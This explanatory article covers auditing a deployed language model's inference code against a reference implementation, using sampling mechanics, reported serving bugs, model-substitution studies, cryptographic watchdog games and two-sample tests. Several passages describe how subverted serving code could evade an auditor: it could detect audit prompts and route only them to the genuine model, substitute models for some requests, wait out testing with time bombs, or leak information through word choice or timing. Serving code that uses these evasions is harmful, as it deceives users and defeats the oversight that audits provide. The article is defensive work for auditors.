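# Checking a Deployed AI Model's Inference Code by Comparing Its Outputs with a Reference

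## What the auditor is trying to check

A large language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. To answer a user, a company needs a program that loads the weights onto processors, feeds in the user's words and turns the resulting numbers back into words. That program, together with its settings and hardware, is the inference implementation. An auditor who examines a model before release examines one particular inference implementation. The developer then serves the public from its own machines, and the auditor sees only the outputs returned over the network.

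*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what evidence AI audits need, argues that an auditor should at least be able to query the system, because the results are then sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That match is assured only for the system the auditor queried, on the day of the query. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, describes how it can later fail through "configuration drift", meaning changes to prompts, filters, routing and tool access that can alter a product's behaviour while the model stays the same. It also warns against treating a test setup as a proxy for production.

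The auditor has to compare the audited reference implementation with whatever the developer is running now. A written specification states which model, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed an honest implementation must use.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". The server usually adds its own text first, such as a system prompt with standing instructions. It may run a safety classifier on the request, and it picks a machine to handle the job. A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number.

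The forward pass is the calculation that applies the model's weights to the tokens. It produces a list of scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary (128,256 for Meta's Llama 3). A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. To get probabilities, the software divides each logit by a setting called the temperature, exponentiates the results and scales them to sum to one.

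If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the top token becomes more likely. Most services also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k filtering keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then randomly samples one of the remaining tokens. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for verifying inference, most modern engines do this by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each remaining logit and choosing the token with the largest total. A seed fixes the random numbers, so the same seed and logits give the same token. The software appends the token to the text and repeats the process until the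 answer is complete.

Inference code can change the output at nearly all of these steps without changing the weights. It can rewrite the prompt or send the request to a different model. It can run the arithmetic at lower precision, or add a fixed "steering vector" to the model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction. It can also alter the temperature, the filters or the random draw, or edit the text before returning it.

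Even the order in which software applies the temperature and the top-p filter matters. In the toy example, with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.85, filtering first keeps two tokens, and the runner-up appears about 12% of the time, whereas applying the temperature first leaves only the top token. Both programs have the same weights and advertised settings, so if the specification omits the order, an auditor can't use it to decide which program is correct.

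In June 2026, Anthropic released two commercial products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, and when they detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An auditor who verified only the weights would miss this difference between the products.

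### Bugs, savings and subversion

A deployed implementation can differ from its reference because someone made a mistake, wanted to save money, or deliberately altered it to do something hidden.

Mistakes are the best documented of these, mostly because of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The earliest began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

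From 25 August to 2 September, a misconfiguration on the servers that run on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user writing in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic gives no percentage and says only that the problem affected "a small subset of users".

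The remaining fault dates from 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) and is the most instructive for an auditor. Engineers had rewritten the code that selects tokens and removed a workaround from December 2024, believing they had fixed the root cause of an older problem. The workaround had hidden a defect in a fast, approximate version of top-k filtering. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, produced a routine that sometimes discarded the most probable token. The same source code gave correct results on ordinary processors, but on the TPUs its behaviour depended on which unrelated operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault on its Haiku 3.5 model and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September,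 after user complaints consistent with the same bug, and could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the problems partly because the model often recovers from an isolated error, so benchmark scores barely change. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the bad conversations, and the symptoms varied between hardware platforms, which made the complaints look random. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent.

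Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but a similar problem occurred the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a system-prompt instruction to be brief. The evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. These changes were in the product around the model and did not affect the company's programming interface (API). An auditor sending test prompts to the API would have correctly found nothing wrong with it, so a specification has to define which parts of the system count as the implementation.

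A more suspicious cause is that the provider is saving money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that bills for a large model but quietly serves a smaller one from the same family, or a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory and computing time. Measurements suggest that mismatches are common among resellers and third-party hosts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave a different distribution of outputs from the weights Meta had released, as of summer 2024. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed a test meant to identify the model behind them. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored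 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a measured difference doesn't identify its cause or anyone's intent.

Subversion, the cause this subject is named for, means that somebody has deliberately altered the implementation to serve a hidden purpose while it still appears to follow the specification. The altered implementation might covertly give one group of users worse answers or leak information through its choice of words. The statistics look much the same as for a bug, but whoever altered the implementation can try to evade the test. For example, Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit prompts and sends only those to the genuine model.

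The release of Fable 5 showed how little can separate subversion from company policy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original system card, which said the service would limit the model's effectiveness on requests to help build rival AI systems. It would do this through altered prompts, steering vectors or small add-on weights, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within days of the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had switched to a visible handover to Opus 4.8 after an outcry. A saboteur would choose the same techniques. The original measure counted as policy only because a passage in the 319-page system card described it, and an auditor whose specification lacked that passage would have had to call it a deviation.

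### What "the same" can mean

"The deployed system matches the reference" can stand for at least three claims, and they come apart in practice.

The auditor could check whether the deployed code and the reference produce the same outputs, token for token. When tokens are sampled at random, this check works only if both use the same seed, and even then rounding differences between machines running the correct code can occasionally change a token. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling randomness by making the software always take the most likely token. But Gao and colleagues point out that the check then ignores the rest of the distribution, which also affects the text users get when they sample.

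A weaker claim is that the two systems have the same output distribution, meaning that for every prompt, each possible answer has the same probability under both. They can still give different answers to the same prompt.

The last claim is that they run the same code. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, each with its own optimisations, and aims for equivalent quality on all of them, so a provider can honestly run different code. Conversely, the compiler fault produced wrong outputs from correct source code. Two programs can also agree on every prompt an auditor tries and differ on another. The auditor wants to reach a conclusion about the code, but outputs are evidence about it only through the other two claims.

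### What each kind of access can settle

Papers on AI auditing use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access inconsistently, so it is safer to state what the auditor can access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, and white-box access is full access, including the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, follow these definitions and count log-probabilities and control over the sampling algorithm as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the serving logs and configuration but cannot see the model's internals.

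| The auditor gets | Question it can address | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Do the outputs follow the reference distribution on these prompts? | Small or rare changes, and every untested prompt |
| Log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) | Did the forward pass give the right probabilities? | Whether the sampler really drew from them |
| The text and its seed | Would the reference have produced this very token? | Token flips caused by rounding |
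| Activations (the model's intermediate numbers) | Did the specified model process this text? | Where the text came from |
| Weights and code | What would an honest implementation do on any prompt? | Whether the production machines run that code |

In the activations row, a match proves only that the model could process the text, not that its sampling procedure generated it, even though activations lie deeper inside the system than text does. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the true model over that text afterwards, and hand over activations that match perfectly. The seed largely solves this problem because it fixes the random numbers, so there is almost always only one right token.

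According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators have only the access described in the table's top row. Companies limit access partly out of reluctance, but also because log-probabilities can leak details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. Every output comparison in the table needs trustworthy reference output. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers only models with public weights, for which the auditor can run a reference copy independently.

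### The vocabulary of a test

In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is the claim assumed to be true unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the deployed implementation is honest, which Cai and colleagues write as P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x). This means that for any prompt x, the real service produces every output y with the same probability as the specified model. The test's false positive rate is how often it flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it flags a dishonest one.

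Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are by taking the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a list of possible outputs, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each output's two probabilities.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the deployed system with 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The probabilities differ by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.10. If an auditor asks once and flags the system when the answer isn't A, the false positive rate is 30%, the probability of B or C under the reference. The power is 40%, the probability of B or C in deployment. No rule based on a single answer can have a power that exceeds its false positive rate by more than these 10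 percentage points.

More samples make the alteration much easier to detect. If the auditor asks 100 times, independently, and flags the system when 39 or more answers are not A, the chance of flagging an honest system (the false positive rate) is about 3%, and the chance of flagging the altered one (the power) is about 62%. With 400 samples and a threshold of 136, the false positive rate is just under 5% and the power is above 99%.

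If only a random fraction of requests gets the altered behaviour, the distance shrinks in proportion. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests in its first weeks, and at that rate a distance of 0.10 becomes 0.0008. An auditor who counts the answers that are not A, at the same 5% false positive rate, would then need roughly two million samples for an 80% chance of detecting the change. This calculation assumes independent samples, but the real error was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server as the first. An auditor who sent many messages in one conversation would therefore have gathered samples that were nearly all good or nearly all bad.

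## The detection game borrowed from subverted cryptography

Cryptographers have worked on a version of the auditor's problem since the 1990s. They study attackers who replace a trusted program with one that looks right from outside, and they model detecting the replacement as a game with exact rules. They wrote the rules for encryption, and some don't work for a program that runs a language model.

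### Where the game comes from

An encryption program takes a message and a secret key and returns a ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can read. Most users never inspect the program. *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography* (Young and Yung, 1996) considers a maker who exploits this by building in a trapdoor. The program's outputs look normal to users, but the maker can extract the users' secrets from those outputs. The study of such attacks is called kleptography.

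Some cryptographers thought subverted cryptography far-fetched until 2013, when Edward Snowden released internal documents of the US National Security Agency. *Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Encryption without Random Oracles* (Bemmann, Berndt et al., 2023) quotes the documents on a project to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". The paper's main example is Dual_EC, a random number generator with two fixed constants. The generator is secure if the constants are unrelated, but a designer who secretly picks related ones can reconstruct its internal state.

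*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) formalized this worry as the algorithm substitution attack. One attack in the paper works on any scheme that includes a fresh, publicly readable random number in each ciphertext. The subverted program picks a random position in the user's key, then encrypts the key bit at that position, the position itself and some random padding together under the attacker's key. It puts the result where the random number should be. Messages still decrypt normally. The attacker can expect to recover every bit of a 128-bit key after about 620 ciphertexts.

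Machine learning has its own branch of this work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) credits Young and Yung as forerunners, but the backdoors it describes are in the model. A subverted inference implementation changes the program that runs the model and leaves the model itself unchanged, which is closer to the cryptographers' original case.

### One round of the game

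Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, give a compact version of the detection game. The tester in it is called the watchdog, and a round goes like this:

1. A random draw fixes the attacker's key, and a hidden coin toss selects either the honest or the subverted algorithm.
2. The watchdog sends a query. It chooses the user's key, the message to encrypt, the algorithm's internal state, and even the "attacker message", which is the information a subverted algorithm should smuggle out.
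3. The selected algorithm answers with a ciphertext and its new state. The honest algorithm ignores the attacker message.
4. The watchdog sends as many further queries as it has time for, then guesses how the coin landed.

The watchdog therefore controls almost everything except the coin and the attacker's key, which it never sees. Because it can set the algorithm's state, it can also reset the algorithm to an earlier point and query it again. This exposes any subversion that relies on a record of its earlier actions.

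A watchdog that guesses at random wins half the time. A watchdog's advantage measures how much better it does than that. It is the probability that the watchdog outputs "subverted" when the algorithm is subverted, minus the probability that it does so when the algorithm is honest. In statistical terms, this is the power minus the false positive rate. The auditor who asked once and flagged every answer other than A had a power of 40% and a false positive rate of 30%, which gives an advantage of 0.10, and would win 55% of rounds.

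Papers use different scales for this quantity. Bellare and colleagues double the probability of winning and subtract one, which gives the same 0.10. Berndt and Liśkiewicz use the distance between the probability of winning and one half, so they would report 0.05.

The watchdog's largest possible advantage depends on its computing power. Two algorithms are statistically indistinguishable if even a watchdog with unlimited computing power has a negligible advantage, which means that their output distributions are almost identical. They are computationally indistinguishable if every watchdog with a realistic amount of computing power has a negligible advantage. This can be true even when their output distributions are far apart.

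The attack on the random numbers shows the gap between a watchdog with unlimited time and one limited to feasible computation. Suppose the attacker's key also has 128 bits, and a watchdog that knows the user's key collects 200 ciphertexts. With unlimited time, it could try every possible attacker key, unpack the 200 supposed random numbers with it, and compare each unpacked bit with the user's key. The true attacker key matches in all 200 comparisons, while a wrong one matches in each with probability one half. If the numbers really are random, the chance that any of the 2^128 candidates matches in all 200 is at most 2^−72, so this watchdog almost never errs. But no computer can try 2^128 keys. For a watchdog that makes a million queries, the bound Bellare and colleagues prove is less than 10^−24, plus whatever chance there is of breaking the attacker's cipher.

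Research on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let a key holder recognise generated text, already uses the same kind of game for language models. *SoK* (2024), a survey of AI watermarking, calls a watermark undetectable if no efficient tester without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even when it chooses each query based on earlier answers. The survey defines only this computational version because the statistical one is impossible. It also notes that an undetectable watermark cannot lower any quality score that a tester could efficiently compute, since the drop would reveal the watermark. Likewise, if subverted inference code noticeably lowers average scores on prompts the auditor can sample, the auditor can use those scores to detect it.

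### How much the answers can reveal

The watchdog's advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance. Suppose the watchdog sends one fixed prompt once. The honest implementation returns reply y with probability P(y), and the subverted one returns it with probability Q(y). Any rule the watchdog follows amounts to a set S of replies that make it say "subverted". Its power is Q(S), its false positive rate is P(S), and its advantage is Q(S) − P(S).

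Each reply y on the list contributes Q(y) − P(y) to the advantage, so the best list contains exactly the replies that subversion makes more likely. That list's advantage is, by definition, the total variation distance, d. Deciding borderline cases at random doesn't help, because a randomised rule is an average of fixed rules. In the example with answers A, B and C, the best list is B and C, and each contributes 0.05.

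With n independent samples, the advantage can be at most n × d. The proof uses n + 1 hypothetical services, numbered 0 to n, that each give n replies. Service k draws its first k replies from the subverted distribution and the rest from the honest one, so service 0 is entirely honest and service n entirely subverted. Consecutive services differ only in the distribution of one reply. If a watchdog could tell two of them apart with an advantage above d, it could also exceed the limit of d for a single reply by generating the other n − 1 replies itself. Each of the n steps from service 0 to service n therefore adds at most d to the advantage. If the prompts differ, the bound is the sum of their distances.

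Bellare and colleagues use a bound of this form for an attack that slightly biases the honest program's random choices. With only 7 random bits per ciphertext, the distance is 2^−128. A detector making q queries therefore has an advantage of at most q × 2^−128, plus the chance of breaking the function that hides the bias.

The bound can be far from what a real test achieves. At a distance of 0.0008, the auditor who counted answers other than A needed about two million samples for an 80% chance of detection. If the same distance came from a reply that the reference never gives, such as one with a stray Thai character, seeing that reply once would be enough to detect the difference, and about 2,000 samples would give the same 80% chance. Because the bound has to cover the second case, it greatly overstates the chance of detection in the first.

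It also assumes that the watchdog knows Q, which it needs to draw up the best list. Bellare and colleagues warn that even when the possible advantage is large, users "probably wouldn't know what to look for". They consider the advantage informative only when it is demonstrably small, because then every test of the outputs fails and users can only take the code apart. An auditor hopes for a large possible advantage, but that only means that a good test exists, and somebody still has to find it.

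### Testing once or watching all the time

Chow, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite*, distinguish two kinds of watchdog. An offline watchdog tests the implementation once and passes or fails it, as an industrial laboratory might. An online watchdog also checks the full record of communications while the system is in use. It catches more, but someone has to attach it to the running system and collect every exchange.

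Some attacks get past any offline watchdog. A time bomb makes the program behave correctly until testing ends. An input trigger makes the program misbehave on one secret input. For example, a subverted digital signature program might reveal its signing key when asked to sign a message that the attacker picked at random in advance. An offline watchdog would have to hit on that message by chance, whereas an online one observes it when the attacker sends it.

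The 2014 model excluded such triggers by assuming that every subverted ciphertext decrypts correctly. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, objected that this "seemingly benign assumption" severely limits the attacker. An attacker might accept one message in a billion failing to decrypt in exchange for a key. For a chatbot, the corresponding assumption would be that every altered reply still looks like a proper answer, and an auditor has no reason to assume this.

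An audit before release is an offline test. Sending fresh test prompts every week afterwards would catch a time bomb once it had gone off, but the auditor would still have to guess any trigger. An online watchdog would have to read users' conversations, and Anthropic's privacy rules largely prevented its own engineers from doing that during the faults of 2025. The watchdog would also have only one reply to most prompts, and it would need the reference's behaviour on those same prompts.

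The order in which the two sides move also matters. Bemmann, Berndt and colleagues want a single watchdog that works against every attacker, so the attacker may know the test in advance, though not the random choices made while running it. Their watchdogs feed the program uniformly random inputs and compare the results with the specification. That suits encryption, where any string of bits is a plausible message, but a random string of tokens is gibberish that a provider could easily recognise as a test. An AI auditor therefore has to draw prompts at random from a distribution that resembles real traffic.

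### The objection from cost

Most of these definitions are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as keys get longer. A watchdog counts as efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the key length, and as successful if its chance of detecting subversion doesn't shrink faster than the inverse of every polynomial. *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs* (Bemmann, Chen and Jager, 2021) argues that such a watchdog may be useless in practice, since it might have to run for longer than the attacker does.

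They illustrate this with a subversion that affects a random 1/P² of inputs, where P is the number of tests the watchdog can run. If P is 1,000, one input in a million is affected, and 1,000 tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting one. The watchdog succeeds under the asymptotic definition because its chance of detection, about 1/P, is not negligible. But a service with a billion requests a day would give about a thousand altered replies in that time.

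Repeating a test about ε^−1 × log(δ^−1) times raises its detection probability from ε to 1 − δ. A test that catches the subversion one time in a million must be run about 4.6 million times to catch it with 99% probability.

Bemmann, Chen and Jager respond by giving explicit limits on running time and redesigning the cryptography so that a short test is enough. Their basic scheme generates, say, 128 separate keys and combines them so that the result is safe if even one was made honestly. An attacker who corrupts half of the inputs almost certainly leaves at least one good key, and 128 test runs would almost certainly expose the corruption. But there is no obvious way to combine 128 chatbot replies so that one untampered reply cancels out the bad ones.

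A watchdog in the cryptographic game must also be "correct", meaning that it never rejects an honest implementation. This is easy when the specification allows only one right output for each input, but impractical for sampled text, where an honest service can produce any reply with non-zero probability. A test that never flagged honest code could flag only replies that the reference never gives, so an auditor who compares samples must accept some false positives. The repetition formula then becomes too optimistic, because repeated runs accumulate false alarms along with detections.

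### From encryption to inference

The game can be rewritten for a language model element by element.

| In the encryption game | In AI inference | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest algorithm | Reference implementation | Only if the specification is complete |
| Subverted algorithm | Subverted implementation | Yes |
| User's key, chosen by the watchdog | Model weights | No: the developer fixes them and often keeps them secret |
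| Attacker's key | A secret trigger or key in the altered code | Yes |
| Attacker message | Information to leak through the choice of words | Partly: an alteration that only makes answers worse has no message |
| Query | Prompt and sampling settings | Yes, but the provider may recognise a test |
| Output | Text, sometimes with log-probabilities | Yes |
| State | Conversation, caches, other jobs in the batch, choice of server, date | Mostly no: the auditor controls only the conversation |
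| Honest oracle (a source of honest outputs on request) | Reference outputs for the same prompts | Only if someone can run the reference |

The weights are the nearest match for the user's key because the honest algorithm can't run without them. A cryptographic watchdog knows the algorithm and chooses the key, so it can produce honest ciphertexts at any time. In the closely related game for steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking communication, Berndt and Liśkiewicz explicitly give the tester honest samples. Cai and colleagues study an auditor with no direct access to the weights or the servers. This auditor has to get honest samples from another source, which may not exist for a proprietary model.

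A cryptographic watchdog can reset the algorithm's state and query it again under identical conditions. An AI auditor can start a new conversation, but the next request may reach another server, share a batch with other users' requests, or arrive after a software update. Two replies to the same prompt may therefore come from different distributions even when nobody has tampered with the code.

The coin toss changes most when the game is applied to a deployed model. In the game, one toss decides which algorithm answers every query in the round. A provider can in effect toss a new coin for each request, and weight it by account, prompt or time of day. Cai and colleagues analyse one such attack, randomised substitution, in which the provider swaps the model for only some requests. The game has no rule ensuring that the auditor's requests and the public's go to the same code.

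Neither version of the game covers timing. Bellare and colleagues exclude it from their model, although they note that subverted code could "stutter" its output to leak a key. A chatbot that shows its reply word by word could likewise leak a secret through its pauses, and a comparison of the finished texts would miss it.

Nearly all these differences leave the AI auditor weaker than the cryptographic watchdog, so negative results carry over better than positive ones. A subversion that defeats a watchdog with honest samples and control over the state also defeats an auditor with neither, and cryptographers have proved that some substitutes pass every efficient test. If a proof shows that some watchdog would catch a subversion, we have to check each row of the table before concluding that the auditor would catch it too.

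### What a result allows the auditor to conclude

If the auditor sets the false positive rate at 5% and the service fails, the auditor can conclude that a service with the reference's output distribution on those prompts would produce a result at least this extreme no more than 5% of the time. This is a reason to reject the null hypothesis, but it doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the provider is dishonest.

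The test with 100 samples flags about 3% of honest services and 62% of those with the alteration it is designed to detect. If 10 of 1,000 services have that alteration and the rest are honest, the test will flag about 30 honest services and 6 altered ones. Only about one in six flagged services is altered, so a sensible auditor would repeat the test on fresh samples before accusing anyone.

Even a repeatable failure shows only that the two sets of outputs differ. The cause could be subversion, a bug, a cost-saving change, a gap in the specification, ordinary rounding differences, or a mistake in the auditor's copy of the reference. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as the source code or an admission, to call the difference subversion.

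When a service passes the test, the auditor can rule out only the differences that the test would probably have caught. If the share of answers other than A rises from 30% to 40%, the test with 400 samples detects the change more than 99% of the time, so a pass is good evidence against a change that large. If the share rose only to 31%, the altered service would still pass about 90% of the time.

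If each request has only one correct output, the auditor can instead estimate an upper limit on the rate of deviation. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of requests from the same source would deviate. This does not rule out a trigger that affects one request in a million.

Both conclusions concern the prompts the auditor sampled, or the pool they came from. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) notes that a user cannot tell from responses alone whether a service runs a model with 70 billion parameters or a substitute a tenth of that size that happens to answer the user's queries. Extending a pass to other prompts, other customers or the following week requires assuming that the provider treats them all alike. A subverter has good reason to make that assumption false,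 and the test provides no evidence for it.

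## Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution

An auditor who can get outputs from both the reference and the deployed system can compare the two sets with a two-sample test. The number of outputs the test needs depends on how much the systems' output distributions differ and on how many distinct outputs the systems can produce.

### How many answers the auditor needs

Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.50, while the deployed system does so with probability 0.55. The auditor wants a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. An alteration could raise or lower the share of "yes" answers, so the auditor flags a share that is unusually high or low.

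The simplest case is an auditor who already knows that the reference probability is 0.50, for instance from running a copy of the weights. In n independent answers, the share of "yes" varies around its true value p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.5/√n here. An honest system's share lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.50 only 5% of the time, so the auditor sets the limits there. The altered system will exceed the upper limit 80% of the time if its true value, 0.55, lies 0.84 standard deviations above that limit. The gap of 0.05 therefore has to span 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations:

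0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n

This gives √n = 28, and n is about 780.

If the auditor also has to sample the reference, chance affects both shares and their variances add, so the required sample doubles to about 1,560 answers from each side. When reference answers cost less than deployed ones, the auditor can collect more of them and make fewer paid requests, because the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n + 1/m for n deployed and m reference answers. With ten reference answers for every deployed one, about 860 deployed answers are enough.

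The gap enters the formula squared, so halving it quadruples the cost.

| Deployed probability of "yes" | Answers needed if the auditor knows the reference probability | Answers needed from each side if the auditor samples both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 780 | 1,560 |
| 0.525 | 3,140 | 6,270 |
| 0.51 | 19,600 | 39,200 |
| 0.505 | 78,500 | 157,000 |

These figures are for a single test. An auditor who repeats it every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the provider is honest throughout. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 tests, this slightly more than doubles the number of answers each test needs.

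### Why whole responses are harder

When there are more than two possible outputs, the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible outputs, k. The problem is called identity testing if the tester knows the reference distribution and closeness testing if the tester has to sample both distributions. To detect a total variation distance of ε between the hardest pairs of distributions, the best identity test needs a number of samples proportional to √k/ε², and the best closeness test needs a number proportional to the larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

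With two outputs, both expressions reduce to roughly 1/ε², as in the yes-or-no example. For one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 and a distance of 0.10, they give about 36,000 and 55,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. A response of 50 tokens has about 10^255 possible values, whose square root is about 10^128, more samples than any auditor could collect.

The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem. If the tester knows nothing about how outputs relate to each other, they can use only how often each output recurs. With k equally likely outputs, repeats become common only after about √k samples.

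Real text is easier to test than this worst case because, as Gao and colleagues note, a language model usually gives substantial probability to only a few tokens at each position. But ten long answers to the same prompt may still all be different, so practical tests compare some feature of the responses, such as which words appear where. The choice of feature determines which alterations the test can detect with a small sample.

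### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues call their version of the problem Model Equality Testing. Their test measures how similar responses are within each set of samples and across the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, responses from different sets should be about as similar as responses from the same set.

A function called a kernel assigns a similarity score to each pair of responses. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the deployed set, minus twice the average between the two sets. The test compares only responses to the same prompt.

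Suppose every response has two words. The auditor gets "red cat" and "red dog" from the reference, and "blue cat" and "blue dog" from the deployed system. The two reference responses match in one position, and so do the two deployed ones. Across the sets, two of the four pairs match in one position and the other two don't match, for an average of 0.5 matching positions per pair. The statistic is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

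To judge whether a statistic of 1 is large, the auditor can pool the responses, shuffle the labels "reference" and "deployed", and recompute the statistic. The permutation p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. Four responses can be split into two pairs in only three ways. Separating red from blue gives 1, separating cats from dogs also gives 1, and the remaining split gives −2. The p-value is 2/3, so the auditor has no evidence of a difference.

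Shuffling needs no extra reference samples but can reduce the test's power somewhat. For their main simulations, Gao and colleagues instead drew 1,000 fresh pairs of sample sets from the reference to see how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed.

The Hamming kernel works with small samples because it counts partial matches. A stricter kernel that counts only identical responses could in principle detect any difference, but it would usually find no matches in a small sample. But the Hamming kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the reference outputs "red cat" or "blue dog" half the time each, and the deployed system outputs "red dog" or "blue cat" half the time each. Those frequencies are identical, so the true MMD is zero even though the two systems never give the same response.

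Gao and colleagues tried the test on altered copies of open-weight models. They used sets of 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text in one of five languages, and collected 50-token continuations at temperature 1. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, or 250 from each side, the median power was 77.4% at a 5% significance level. The alterations were lower numerical precision and a watermark that favours certain tokens. Detection rates varied widely between models:

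| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No alteration (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

At this sample size, the test barely distinguishes the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B from the original, and it flags the 8-bit Gemma-2 no more often than the unaltered one. An auditor therefore can't assume that the test's power for a particular model equals the median. The auditor has to measure it by altering a copy of that model, which requires the weights.

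Other changes were easier to find. The test flagged Llama-3 8B more than half the time after 42 steps of further training on code, even though the prompts were still Wikipedia text. It also detected every replacement of one model by another, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs. These replacement tests compared characters because different models divide text into different tokens. Comparing characters lowers the power, but auditors of commercial services often have to do it because many services return only text.

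The audit of 31 commercial Llama endpoints used a lenient standard. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of Meta's weights, at a 1% significance level, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. For one Wikipedia snippet about a book on horror films, three sample continuations from Perplexity all gave the same New York publisher and the year 1988, while three from the reference gave varying details. Measured by MMD, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

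### One answer per prompt

A provider could spot an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times, because that is unusual for a customer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test in which the auditor sends each prompt to the deployed system only once, using prompts that resemble ordinary users' requests. The auditor does all the repeated sampling on their own copy of the reference.

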